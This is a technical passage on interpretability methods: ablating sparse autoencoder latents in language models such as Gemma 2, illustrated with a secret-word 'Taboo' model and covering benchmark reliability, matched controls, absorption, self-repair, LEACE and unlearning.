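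Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran both tests five times on two Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The average scores show how much the choice of $n$ matters:

| Latents ablated | SCR, 16,000 latents | SCR, 65,000 latents | TPP, 16,000 latents | TPP, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.048 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
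| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 | 0.138 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 | 0.220 | 0.157 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.400 | 0.345 |

SCR peaks at 50 latents in the smaller SAE and then falls by more than the variation between runs. Perhaps the later latents also carry information about profession, which the classifier needs. In the larger SAE, SCR levels off after 50. TPP is still rising at 500 latents in both SAEs.

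The smaller SAE has the higher SCR score up to a budget of 50, and the larger one has the higher score at 100 and 500. Karvonen and colleagues reported in *SAEBench* that SCR at a fixed budget fell as most types of SAE grew wider. They favor the explanation that wider SAEs split a concept over more specific latents, so ten latents cover less of it. They also considered whether the cause was that ten latents are a smaller fraction of a wider SAE, but the wider SAEs still did worse across a range of budgets. Anyone comparing two SAEs on the "smile" model should therefore compare their full curves of score against budget.

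### How reliable the two benchmarks are

Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs, partly because the scores can get worse as an SAE trains. With 500 latents ablated, both scores fell during training. TPP fell on every SAE tested whenever 50 or more latents were ablated, and SCR fell with only 10 ablated for two of the four SAEs in one comparison. If a barely trained SAE scores higher than a finished one, the score is probably measuring something other than quality.

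Another reason comes from artificial activations that Chanin built from 16,384 known directions. Because the true directions are known, we can measure how closely each SAE's decoder directions match them and check whether better SAEs get higher scores. Across the SAEs tested, the rank correlation between SCR and this match was 0.65 with 10 latents ablated, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500. Better SAEs therefore tend to get higher SCR scores when 10 latents are ablated, but lower scores when 500 are. Even with 10 latents, a perfect SAE built from the true directions scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

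TPP had almost no correlation with the match at 10 latents (−0.03). The correlation rose to 0.60 at 500 latents, but it was higher (0.71) on control tasks about directions that were probably too rare for the SAEs to have learned. TPP is also very noisy when few latents are ablated. On the smaller Gemma Scope SAE, the standard deviation between runs at 10 latents was 39 per cent of the average score.

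The scores do detect some faults. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder so that each latent wrote another latent's direction, SCR fell from 0.208 to −0.002. TPP also fell, from 0.046 to 0.004, but this is less convincing because the first figure had a standard deviation of 0.029. Sparse probing, a test that reads the latents without ablating anything, hardly changed (0.858 and 0.857).

The evidence on training is also mixed. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SCR and TPP both rose on average during training when they ablated up to 50 latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens of activations, with the same number of training steps. TPP barely changed, and SCR went up and down without a clear trend. The results don't directly conflict, because Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues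 varied the amount of distinct data, while Chanin followed each SAE through its training. But for one type of SAE, only 2 per cent of latents at 5 million tokens closely matched latents in the 500-million-token version. TPP can apparently stay the same when nearly all the individual latents are different, so a good TPP score doesn't guarantee that any particular latent is stable.

Most of these criticisms concern ranking one SAE against another. A Taboo experiment usually tests what the latents of a single SAE do, so it can avoid many of the problems. However, it shouldn't copy the benchmarks' readout. Both benchmarks apply a probe directly to the SAE's output without running the rest of the language model, so they can't show whether the model uses the latents.

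The design of TPP is still worth borrowing. In a model that hides both "leaf" and "moon", the experimenter can ablate the top $n$ latents for "leaf" and subtract the loss in the "moon" hints from the loss in the "leaf" hints, then repeat this with the two words swapped. The average of the two differences, plotted against $n$, should rise while the ablations are selective and fall once they damage both words.

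### Matching random latents on frequency and size

A control that draws latents at random from the whole dictionary is usually too easy to beat. In the induction test, the SAE had 100 of its 16,384 latents active at each token, so a random set of 50 would contain about 0.3 active latents at a typical token. Ablating 50 random latents lowered the score by less than a point, which mainly shows that ablation has almost no effect when almost none of the chosen latents are active.

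McKenzie and colleagues used a stronger control. They measured how often each latent was active in ordinary replies and how strongly it fired when active. They then drew three random sets of 26 latents that matched the 26 self-correction latents on both measures, and ablated each set on the same prompts and random seeds as in the original ablation.

| Condition | Replies | Model restarted its answer | Restarted and improved |
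|---|---|---|---|
| No latents ablated | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 chosen latents | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 matched random latents, three sets | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The quality of the first attempt was similar in all three conditions (26.3, 27.4 and 27.1 out of 100), so the effect of ablating the chosen latents did not come from damaging the model's writing in general. The random ablations raised the rate of successful correction slightly, but within the margin of error.

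The matching may still have been imperfect, because McKenzie and colleagues took the activation statistics from replies without steering but ran the experiment with steering. In replies with a correction, the chosen latents fired 4.4 times as strongly during the off-topic part as they did in replies without a correction. There was no particular reason for the random latents to become more active there, so zeroing them probably removed less. Measuring the statistics on the text where the ablation will happen avoids this problem. For a Taboo model, that text is the model's own hints, and the statistics should come from the tokens in the position set.

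With three random sets, it is hard to know how much random sets differ from one another. Hoang and colleagues used 20 random trials for each task. The size of the set also has to suit the task and the SAE. The groups of latents they linked to copying a token pattern had 4 or 5 members, while those for applying made-up rules had 20 to 78, depending on the SAE.

A matched random latent should also be unrelated to the concept. If the draw includes a latent for "grin" or "teeth", the control may damage the "smile" hints for the same reason as the real ablation. The experimenter can exclude latents with high attribution to the hints and latents whose decoder directions are close to a chosen latent's. The experimenter shouldn't exclude every latent that has any effect on the hints, because a control that cannot affect them can't reveal general damage.

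### Matching the size of the edit

Even when each random latent matches a chosen one, the total edits can differ in size. Suppose the experimenter ablates four latents, each with activation 5 and a decoder direction of length one. If the four directions are at right angles, the edit has length

$$\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2 + 5^2 + 5^2} = 10$$

If the ablated latents' directions all point the same way, the combined edit has length 20. Latents for one word probably have similar directions, so ablating them may remove more than ablating unrelated latents with the same activations. The only way to be sure is to measure the length of the combined edit.

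A larger edit does not always have a larger effect. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, ablating the 16 latents best aligned with the probe removed 13.9 per cent of the activation's length and flipped about 6 per cent of answers. Ablating the 16 latents on both lists removed 5.7 per cent and flipped about 12 per cent. The shared latents had nearly five times the effect per unit of length removed, so edit size cannot explain their advantage.

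Noël compared the rarest-firing tenth of a trained SAE's latents with latents that fire at similar rates in an SAE with random directions. The effect of an ablation is the KL divergence between the next-token distributions with and without it. Dividing the effect by the size of the edit reverses the result.

| Measure | Effect of trained latents relative to random ones | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
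| Raw effect | 0.683 | 0.459 to 0.961 |
| Effect divided by edit length | 1.687 | 1.171 to 2.498 |

The two rows point in opposite directions, even though both intervals exclude 1 and either row alone would look like a solid finding. The two ratios suggest that the edits to the random SAE were about two and a half times as long. Such imbalances are common because edit length varies with firing frequency, with a median of 3.60 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.76 for the most frequent tenth.

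Noël recommends reporting the effect per unit of edit length, which is the right measure of whether the model is unusually sensitive to a latent's direction. The raw effect shows whether the model, in normal operation, depends on what the latent contributes. A strongly active latent may matter a great deal because it contributes so much, and dividing by edit length would hide this. A Taboo study is mainly about the model's dependence on the latent, so it should report the raw effect first and use edit length to check that the control was fair.

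Dividing by length also assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the edit's length. For small edits, this is roughly true of a logit, but the KL divergence grows with the square of the length. Doubling the length makes the divergence about four times as large, so the larger edit still looks twice as strong after dividing by length. In Noël's comparison, the random latents had the larger edits, so a fuller correction would probably have favoured the trained latents even more.

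Making the edits equal in the first place avoids the question of what to divide by. If $\Delta_S$ is the vector removed by the chosen latents at a token, and $\Delta_{\text{rand}}$ the vector removed by the random ones, the control can subtract

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_S \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{rand}} \rVert}\,\Delta_{\text{rand}}$$

Rescaling works well when the ratio is close to 1. If the ratio is 5, the control removes five times what the random latents contributed. This is like pushing them far below zero, so the resulting damage may come from an unnatural activation. It is better to draw many random sets, keep those with edits of about the right length, and rescale only to correct the small remaining differences.

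### What the budget counts

How many latents a budget of 20 ablates depends on whether it applies separately to each layer or token. When Poduval and colleagues applied SCR and TPP to SAEs at several layers, they distinguished a global budget of $n$ latents in total from a joint budget of $n$ latents in each layer. With the four layers they used in one model, a joint budget of 20 ablates 80 latents. Similarly, zeroing the 20 most active latents at each token could affect hundreds of latents by the end of a reply, while zeroing the same 20 throughout affects only those 20.

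An ablation covers as many combinations of latent and token as the number of latents times the number of tokens, so zeroing 4 latents at 100 tokens and zeroing 40 latents at 10 tokens both cover 400. But suppose the 4 latents are active at half of their tokens and contribute a vector of length 10 each time, while the 40 are active at a tenth of theirs and contribute a vector of length 2. The first ablation then changes 200 activations and removes vectors with a total length of 2,000, while the second changes 40 and removes a total length of 80. If only the first ablation ruins the hints, we learn little about whether the number of latents or the number of tokens made the difference.

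A study should therefore report the total edit size, $A(P)$, and the number of active latent-token pairs for every combination of budget and position set. The number of pairs is needed because a few very large edits and many small ones can have the same total. On a fixed transcript, both numbers can be computed for every combination from one pass of the unedited model, but in free generation they vary from run to run.

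The experimenter can then plot $R$ against $A$ instead of $n$, with one curve for each position set. If the curves for "all reply tokens" and "the first ten reply tokens" nearly coincide, the amount removed explains most of the difference between the two position sets. If the curve for the first ten tokens is much lower, removing the same amount does more damage there, so those tokens matter for some reason besides how strongly the latents fire.

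## Deciding whether the concept is local or distributed

Varying both the number of latents and the set of token positions produces a grid of results. The most informative cell is the one with the smallest ablation that removes the concept. The experimenter needs to choose a threshold for removal in advance, such as a gap $G$ of at least 0.6 between the signal that remains after a matched random ablation and the signal that remains after the real one.

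| Smallest ablation that works | Best reading | Rival explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few latents, few positions | The model uses the concept at those tokens, and a few latents carry it | The latents do some general job there, or the edit broke the text | Ablate the same latents at other tokens where they fire, and check the hints for a second word |
| Few latents, all positions | A few latents carry the concept, and the model can use it from many tokens | The few positions were badly chosen | Choose positions by attribution, then ablate everywhere except there |
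| Many latents, few positions | The concept matters at one point in the text, and many latents share it | The SAE divided one direction among many latents, or the edit damaged an important token | Remove a single direction at the same tokens |
| Many latents, all positions | The concept is distributed over both | General damage, or a poor ranking of the latents | Rank the latents another way, and remove a single direction |
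| None of them | The hints don't need these latents at this layer | Part of the concept is in the reconstruction error, or later layers compensate | Remove a direction, and repeat at other layers |

Sometimes ablating a few latents at all positions and ablating many latents at a few positions both remove the concept. If the two edits remove similar amounts in total, that total is probably what matters.

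Hoang and colleagues report a real result for the top row. In one of their tasks, the prompt assigns labels to pairs of words, so that "produce" and "smell" together mean "find", and Gemma 2 2B has to give the label for a new list of words. Zeroing nine latents of a TopK SAE at the final token cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while zeroing matched random sets left it at 93.6 per cent on average. Hoang and colleagues chose latents that fire on at least 90 per cent of the examples, whatever the label, so the nine probably help the model look up a label rather than represent a particular one. They zeroed the latents only at the final token, so we don't know whether the same latents matter at earlier tokens.

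Published experiments that test different numbers of latents in combination with different sets of token positions are hard to find, and there may be none for a secret word. Most of the studies discussed so far vary one and hold the other fixed.

### A worked grid for "smile"

The numbers in this example are invented. Each cell gives $R$, the share of the guesser's signal that remains after ablation, with the value for matched random latents in brackets.

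| Latents ablated (invented data) | Five chosen reply tokens | All reply tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.85 (0.99) | 0.80 (0.99) |
| 8 | 0.92 (0.99) | 0.50 (0.97) | 0.30 (0.96) |
| 64 | 0.85 (0.97) | 0.32 (0.84) | 0.12 (0.80) |

The gap $G$ at all tokens is 0.66 with 8 latents and 0.68 with 64, a difference well within the noise of 100 replies. The lowest $R$ is in the bottom right corner, but that alone doesn't show that the word is spread over 64 latents, because ablating 64 random latents also does damage. Positions matter much more than the number of latents. With 8 latents, $G$ rises from 0.07 at the five chosen tokens to 0.47 over the whole reply and 0.66 over the whole conversation.

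The smallest ablation that passes the threshold is therefore 8 latents at all tokens, so the best reading is that the concept is carried by few latents at many positions. It is plausible that the ablation has to cover the whole conversation and not just the reply, because in one of their Taboo models Torrielli and colleagues could read the word at 21 per cent of tokens in the user's messages and 15 per cent in the replies.

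This reading is uncertain because the five tokens may have been a poor choice, and narrow fine-tuning may have made the latents fire everywhere. It is also unclear why the word needs eight latents when the best one alone gives a gap of only 0.19. The model might use eight separate pieces of information, or the SAE might have split one piece across eight latents.

### How an SAE can turn one concept into many latents

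There are at least four ways in which an SAE can make a simple concept look distributed.

An SAE can split one concept across several latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) tested SAEs on naming the first letter of a word, a task with a known answer. In a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one latent fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". Someone who ablated only the lowercase latent might find that the model could still name the first letter of "London" and conclude that the concept "starts with L" is distributed.

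To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues train a probe on the best single latent, then on the best two, and so on. If the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, jumps when they add a latent, that latent probably covers cases the others miss. For example, a "smile" concept might split into one latent for the noun and another for the verb. The two latents that Cywiński and colleagues matched to "dance" are less clearly a split, because both are active on the token "dance" itself.

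**Absorption** occurs when a general latent doesn't fire on certain inputs because a more specific latent represents the general concept there instead. Chanin and colleagues found that latent 6510 fires on most tokens starting with "s" but not on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a component along a "starts with S" probe only about a fifth as large as that of latent 6510, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much along the probe direction.

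Zeroing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's answer for "short". The effect disappeared when the researchers projected the probe's direction out of the latent before ablating it, which left that component in place. The model therefore depended on the part of the "short" latent that represented "starts with S".

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose two concepts have directions $a$ and $b$ at right angles, each of length one, and $b$ never occurs without $a$. When both are present, the activation is $a + b$. Two latents with directions $a$ and $b$ reconstruct it perfectly with activation 1 each, for a total of 2. A single latent with direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs it just as well with activation $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so it incurs a smaller penalty whether the penalty depends on the number of active latents or on their total activation. Chanin and colleagues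 got this solution from a toy SAE with four concepts when they made one depend on another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

In a Taboo model, a latent for "selfie" might absorb part of "smile". Ablating the "smile" latent everywhere would then leave the word intact at exactly the tokens where the hints need it. To test for this, the experimenter can also remove the part of every other latent's contribution that lies along a "smile" direction $\hat v$ of length one:

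$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,d_i - \sum_{j \notin S} f_j(x)\,(d_j \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

If this ruins the hints and ablating $S$ alone does not, the other latents were carrying some of the word.

**Redundant latents.** An SAE can also learn nearly the same decoder direction several times. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found this more often among the most dominant latents, meaning those that account for the largest share of the total activation on an input. These latents were also harder to interpret. If two latents with the same direction each have activation 5, zeroing one removes only half of their combined contribution, and the concept may survive. The experimenter could then mistake a duplicate in the SAE for a backup in the model. Before ablating anything, the experimenter should compare the candidate latents' decoder directions,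 which takes seconds, and check whether the latents fire at the same tokens, because two latents can share a direction but fire at different tokens.

Some concepts vary along a scale or around a circle, and an SAE can represent them with several latents that each cover part of the range. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for latents that fire together and found a group in Gemma 2 2B that responds to the word "of" in phrases about quantity. One latent fires in all of these phrases, and others distinguish "some of" from "all of". The relative strengths of these other latents change gradually along the scale. The phrase tends to be one like "many of" when the "some of" latent is stronger, and one like "almost all of" when the "all of" latent is stronger.

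Clarke and colleagues didn't ablate these latents, and a gradual scale need not be curved. The days of the week are a clearer case, because Clarke and colleagues cite work showing that the days' representations form a circle. A circle needs only two dimensions, but an SAE might give each day its own latent. Zeroing the "Tuesday" latent would then affect only Tuesdays. Removing the whole concept would require zeroing all seven latents or removing a two-dimensional subspace. A single secret word is less likely to have this structure than a day, an age or a quantity. Clarke and colleagues also found that the groups became smaller and rarer in wider SAEs, whereas splitting usually gets worse with width.

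### The same test with different SAEs

If a concept can look local or distributed because of the SAE used, changing the SAE should sometimes change the verdict. Hoang and colleagues ran their ablations with each of their three equally wide SAEs. The table shows accuracy after ablation, with the number of latents in brackets. Accuracy was 100 per cent before ablation and averaged 92 to 99 per cent after matched random ablations.

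| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka Batch TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed a pattern | 95.7% (5) | 65.1% (5) | 64.3% (4) |
| Look up a label | 76.5% (25) | 18.4% (9) | 19.9% (14) |
| Apply a made-up rule | 71.3% (78) | 47.1% (22) | 17.9% (20) |
| Translate a word | 89.9% (27) | 72.9% (14) | 66.0% (16) |

An experimenter with only the TopK SAE would conclude that label lookup depends on a few latents. One with only the ReLU SAE would ablate almost three times as many, see accuracy fall by only a quarter, and conclude that label lookup is distributed. The rule for choosing latents may suit some SAEs better than others, but neither experimenter could tell that from a single SAE.

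In a larger comparison, Cho and colleagues tested whether zeroing their single-token latents lowered the logits of the corresponding tokens more than zeroing matched random latents did. The difference was significant in 178 of 208 layer tests. The table breaks down these 178 results by model and SAE family.

| Model and SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Latents whose token kept its rank |
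|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 95.5% |

The claim that Llama Scope latents are locally redundant is based on the last column. Cho and colleagues tested Llama Scope only on the Llama and DeepSeek models and Gemma Scope only on Gemma models, so the model changed along with the SAE, although they describe the result as a contrast between SAE families on the same base model.

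They measure the last column, "recovery", by applying the logit lens at the edited layer, right after subtracting the latent's contribution. A token counts as recovered if its rank is still within twice its earlier rank. No later layer has run at that point, so the figure does not measure repair by later layers. A high figure means either that other parts of the activation also point toward the token or that the latent contributed little to its rank. The ablation can still affect the output even when recovery is high. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest recovery and also the largest typical drop in the output logit, with a median of 0.37, compared with 0.0055 for Gemma 2 9B.

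That second median is also a reason for caution about the 178 layers, because an effect can be significantly larger than a control's and still be tiny. At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, where Cywiński and colleagues read the secret words, the average drop was 0.27, which lowers a token's odds by about a quarter.

Two comparisons within a single model are more convincing. In Gemma 3 1B, the BatchTopK latents mattered at twice as many layers as the Gemma Scope ones. In Gemma 2 2B, both families have a latent for the token "al" (as in "et al.") at layer 22, and zeroing it lowered the logit by 0.38 with one SAE and 2.72 with the other. Cho and colleagues also compared how many later layers each ablation disturbed. The two families roughly agreed for 93 per cent of pairs for code and mathematics tokens, 48 per cent for content words and 29 per cent for function words. Agreement of 48 per cent is not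 reassuring for a secret word like "smile", which is a content word.

The number of active latents an SAE allows also affects the result. With TopK SAEs at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, the average drop in the logit shrank steadily from 0.152 with 25 active latents per token to 0.036 with 100. The model was the same throughout, but each latent contributed less when more were active. JumpReLU SAEs showed no such trend.

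### Different training seeds

Even SAEs trained in the same way on the same data can learn different latents if they start from different random seeds. The best evidence on whether ablations carry over comes from vision models. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five SAEs in each of three settings on DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors. Li paired each sampled latent with the one in another SAE whose decoder direction was most similar, subject to each latent having only one partner. Li then ablated the two latents separately and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$:

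$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. The pass rates in the three settings were 12, 41 and 70 per cent, and no pair passed when Li shuffled the partners. The lowest rate came from the layer whose SAEs had the most active latents per token.

Splitting doesn't seem to explain the failures. Li also tried to reproduce each latent's effect with a combination of up to eight latents from the other SAE, and hardly any more passed. A similar direction is not enough either, because the two latents also have to fire in the same places and equally strongly. If $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine between the two latents' activations across tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their sizes, the mismatch at the edited layer is

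$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

With $c = 0.98$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $r = 1$, this quantity is 0.236, which would barely pass the same threshold. Li found that it predicted the full test's result for about 99 per cent of pairs, so it is a quick way to look for a "smile" latent's partner in a second SAE. Whether it predicts as well in language models is an open question.

A group of latents may be more stable than any of its members. Neeraj and Sarkar (2026), in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, studied a transformer that classifies jets of particles from simulated collisions. No single latent passed all their tests for effect, meaning and replication across seeds. But ablating the group of latents associated with a jet's mass hurt the classifier more than ablating other groups of equal energy, in every SAE and with every seed they tried. For a Taboo model, this suggests repeating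 the selection procedure on several SAEs and comparing the loss from ablating each set. If ablating each set ruins the hints, it is fairly safe to conclude that the model needs what those latents write, even if one set has 5 latents and another has 40.

### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate what the latents do, because later layers compensate. Rushing and Nanda credit the discovery of this compensation to Wang, Variengien and colleagues, who studied how GPT-2 Small identifies which of two people a sentence refers to. When they ablated the attention heads that copy the right name, other heads took over. McDougall and colleagues later attributed part of this effect to a head in GPT-2 Small that suppresses whatever token the model is already predicting. When an ablation weakens the prediction, the head suppresses it less.

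*The Hydra Effect* reports a similar role for late MLP layers, which lower the probability of the most likely token. It found compensation in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout would be an obvious reason for a model to learn backups, so something else must produce them in these models.

Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

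where DE is the direct effect, the amount that the ablated part itself adds to the correct token's logit. Some of the repair comes from the model's final normalisation. If an ablation in the last layer changes the scale of the final vector from $S$ to $S'$,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the ablated part contributed 0.5, and the scale shrinks by about 2 per cent, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so normalisation alone makes up for more than half of the loss.

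Recent measurements by Ahmad and colleagues suggest that much of the remaining compensation is proportional to the amount removed. They fitted straight lines to the components' contributions with the signal at full strength, neutral and reversed. These lines also predicted the contributions at the settings in between, with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range. They found the same pattern in the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had studied, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line and all seven opposed the main signal.

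If latents behave similarly, self-repair would weaken the effect of every ablation in the grid by roughly the same proportion, so it wouldn't make a local concept look distributed. But it could push the best cell below a fixed threshold, leading the experimenter to try a larger ablation than necessary. A backup that switched on only when the signal was almost gone would be more misleading, because it would cancel the effects of the largest ablations but not those of the small ones.

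For hints, the direct effect is not a very useful quantity, since a "smile" latent probably promotes "photos" mostly through later layers. It is easier to follow the word itself. On a fixed transcript, the experimenter can measure at each layer $\ell$ above the edit how far the ablated run falls short along the "smile" direction:

$$g_\ell = \hat v \cdot \big(x_\ell^{\text{intact}} - x_\ell^{\text{ablated}}\big)$$

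This shortfall stays constant unless later layers respond to the ablation. If it falls from 6 at layer 32 to 2 at layer 40, later layers have either added back two thirds of the word or stopped removing it. Repeating the ablation at several layers shows whether the hints stay good because of that restored part.

### Removing the concept without an SAE

All the problems with splitting, absorption and seeds come from the SAE, so a natural check is to remove the concept without one. The experimenter collects activations with the word and without it, for example from a model that hides both "leaf" and "moon" while it hints at each. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two averages and $\mu$ the average without the word. Removing the mean-difference direction gives

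$$x' = x - \frac{\delta \cdot (x - \mu)}{\delta \cdot \delta}\;\delta$$

This brings the activation's component along $\delta$ to its normal value for text without the word.

LEACE is a method that removes all information about a concept that a linear classifier could use, while changing the activations as little as possible. For a concept that is either present or absent, it subtracts a multiple of the same vector $\delta$:

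$$x' = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The two edits differ in how they estimate how much of the concept is in $x$. LEACE gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. It normally uses the average of all the activations for $\mu$, which would leave the "leaf" activations partway between the two groups, so the average without the word makes more sense for an ablation.

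If the concept has several dimensions, the experimenter can remove a subspace. With $V$ a matrix of $r$ perpendicular directions of length one,

$$x' = x - V V^\top (x - \mu)$$

and raising $r$ from 1 shows how many dimensions the hints depend on. For the days of the week, $r = 2$ might be enough.

The comparison with the latents should use the same layer, the same tokens and edits of the same size. If one edit is larger, shrinking it is better than enlarging the other, because enlarging a removal pushes the concept past its neutral value. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) matched the average squared change this way when comparing SAE-based removal with simpler methods on vectors that summarise whole documents.

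The choice of random control also matters. Neeraj and Sarkar first compared latents with random directions drawn evenly from the whole space. Between 9 and 63 per cent of ordinary latents beat this control in a test that should have passed 5 per cent, probably because most such directions barely affect the output. They then drew directions from the distribution of the activations, $v \propto \Sigma^{1/2} g$, where $g$ is a vector of random normal numbers, and also compared each latent with latents from an SAE trained on shuffled activations. With both controls, the test passed about 1 per cent or fewer of the latents that should have failed.

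| Ablating the latents | Removing one direction | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ruins the hints | Ruins the hints | One direction is enough, and the number of latents mainly describes the SAE |
| Leaves them good | Ruins the hints | The chosen latents miss part of the concept |
| Ruins the hints | Leaves them good | The concept has several dimensions, or the latents also remove something else that hints need |
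| Leaves them good | Leaves them good | The model relies on another layer or position, or on a nonlinear trace |

To continue the invented example, suppose that ablating the 8 "smile" latents at all tokens makes a typical change of length 12 and leaves $R$ at 0.30, while removing the mean-difference direction makes a change of length 9 and leaves $R$ at 0.27. Scaling the latents' edit down to length 9 leaves $R$ at 0.46, and edits of that length in random directions leave it at 0.95. Removing the one direction therefore lowers $R$ more than an edit of the same size to the eight latents. The most likely explanation is that the SAE split a single direction among the eight latents and mixed in some unrelated content.

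This check is worth running because a search for individual latents could easily miss information that the model uses. Neeraj and Sarkar couldn't certify any single latent, yet when they used LEACE to remove all the standard jet measurements from the vector that summarises a jet, their classifier's accuracy fell from 74.6 to 41.3 per cent. Removing random subspaces with the same number of dimensions lowered it only to 69.9 per cent, so the classifier clearly used the information in those measurements.

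LEACE guarantees linear removal only on the data used to fit it. Kiepura and colleagues could still detect the language of new documents after LEACE in two collections of Swiss texts, with AUC scores of 0.58 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Nonlinear classifiers sometimes recovered much more. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so good hints after LEACE don't prove that the word was absent from that layer.

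### Effects that depend on the context

Each cell in the grid is an average over prompts, and the same latent can do different things in different prompts. Hoang and colleagues zeroed each latent in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. They scaled each change to length one, giving $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and measured agreement by the average cosine between pairs:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

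A value near 1 means that removing the latent always pushes the output in the same direction. This was very rare among the latents that help determine a city's country. But of those latents with enough data, between 14 per cent (in the ReLU SAE) and 36 per cent (in the TopK SAE) had effects that stayed largely within a few dimensions.

Latents for operations such as copying or applying a rule were much less regular. Of 239 latent-task pairs, only three had one consistent direction and three more stayed within a few dimensions. The rest were diffuse or fitted no pattern. This makes sense, because a latent that helps the model copy a word has to raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. These results come from one layer of one small model and cover only the next token.

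Averaging signed changes can make an important latent look unimportant. If zeroing the latent raises a hint word's logit by 2 in half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average change is zero. The experimenter should also report the average absolute change and how much the signed changes vary. In a Taboo model, the same "smile" latent might lead to "photos" in one conversation and "dentists" in another, so the guesser's score is a safer measure than the logit of any single hint word.

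The number of latents needed can also depend on the prompt. If 8 latents are enough when the user asks for a hint but not after a wrong guess, pooling the two kinds of prompt would give an intermediate $R$ that describes neither. Computing a separate grid for each kind requires no extra runs, but each cell needs more replies to limit noise.

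## Whether ablated knowledge stays removed

Ablating the "smile" latents changes the model's activations but not its weights. If the ablation ruins the model's hints, they will be as good as before once the experimenter detaches the hook and starts a new conversation. "The concept is gone" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What ablation during generation adds |
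|---|---|---|
| The concept is silent in this run | The hints fail while the text stays coherent | A direct test |
| The model cannot use the concept in any run | The hints also fail on new kinds of prompt, in other languages and under deliberate attack | Some evidence, but only for runs with the hook attached |
| The weights no longer hold the concept | Retraining restores the concept no faster than it teaches a new one | Nothing, because the weights are the same as before |

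Research on unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, has produced evidence on all three, mostly by targeting knowledge much broader than one secret word.

### Clamping latents below zero

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. They used the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark of four-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. This left 172 of 1,273 questions for the older model, Gemma 2B.

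One latent in that model fires on text about natural selection. Setting it to zero left the probability of the correct answer above 0.99 on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The researchers then tried clamping, which fixes a latent at a chosen value wherever it fires. The probability began to fall at values between −10 and −15, and by about −20 the model gave one wrong answer a probability above 0.99. That value is nearly twice the magnitude of the latent's highest activation on the benchmark's text, which was 10.88.

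The paper concludes that zero ablation is ineffective and that negative values are necessary. One latent and one question are weak evidence for a general rule, since other latents may have carried the same fact. Clamping also doesn't appear to have removed the fact from the model. If it had, the model should have spread its probability over the four options, but it put nearly all of it on a wrong answer.

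The researchers also tested whether the direction of the push mattered by clamping a random latent instead whenever a chosen biology latent fired. In Gemma 2 2B this removed much less knowledge, so the biology directions did contribute. In the older model the random directions worked just as well, so the biology latents may have served only to detect the topic, and any large push may have been enough to disrupt the answer.

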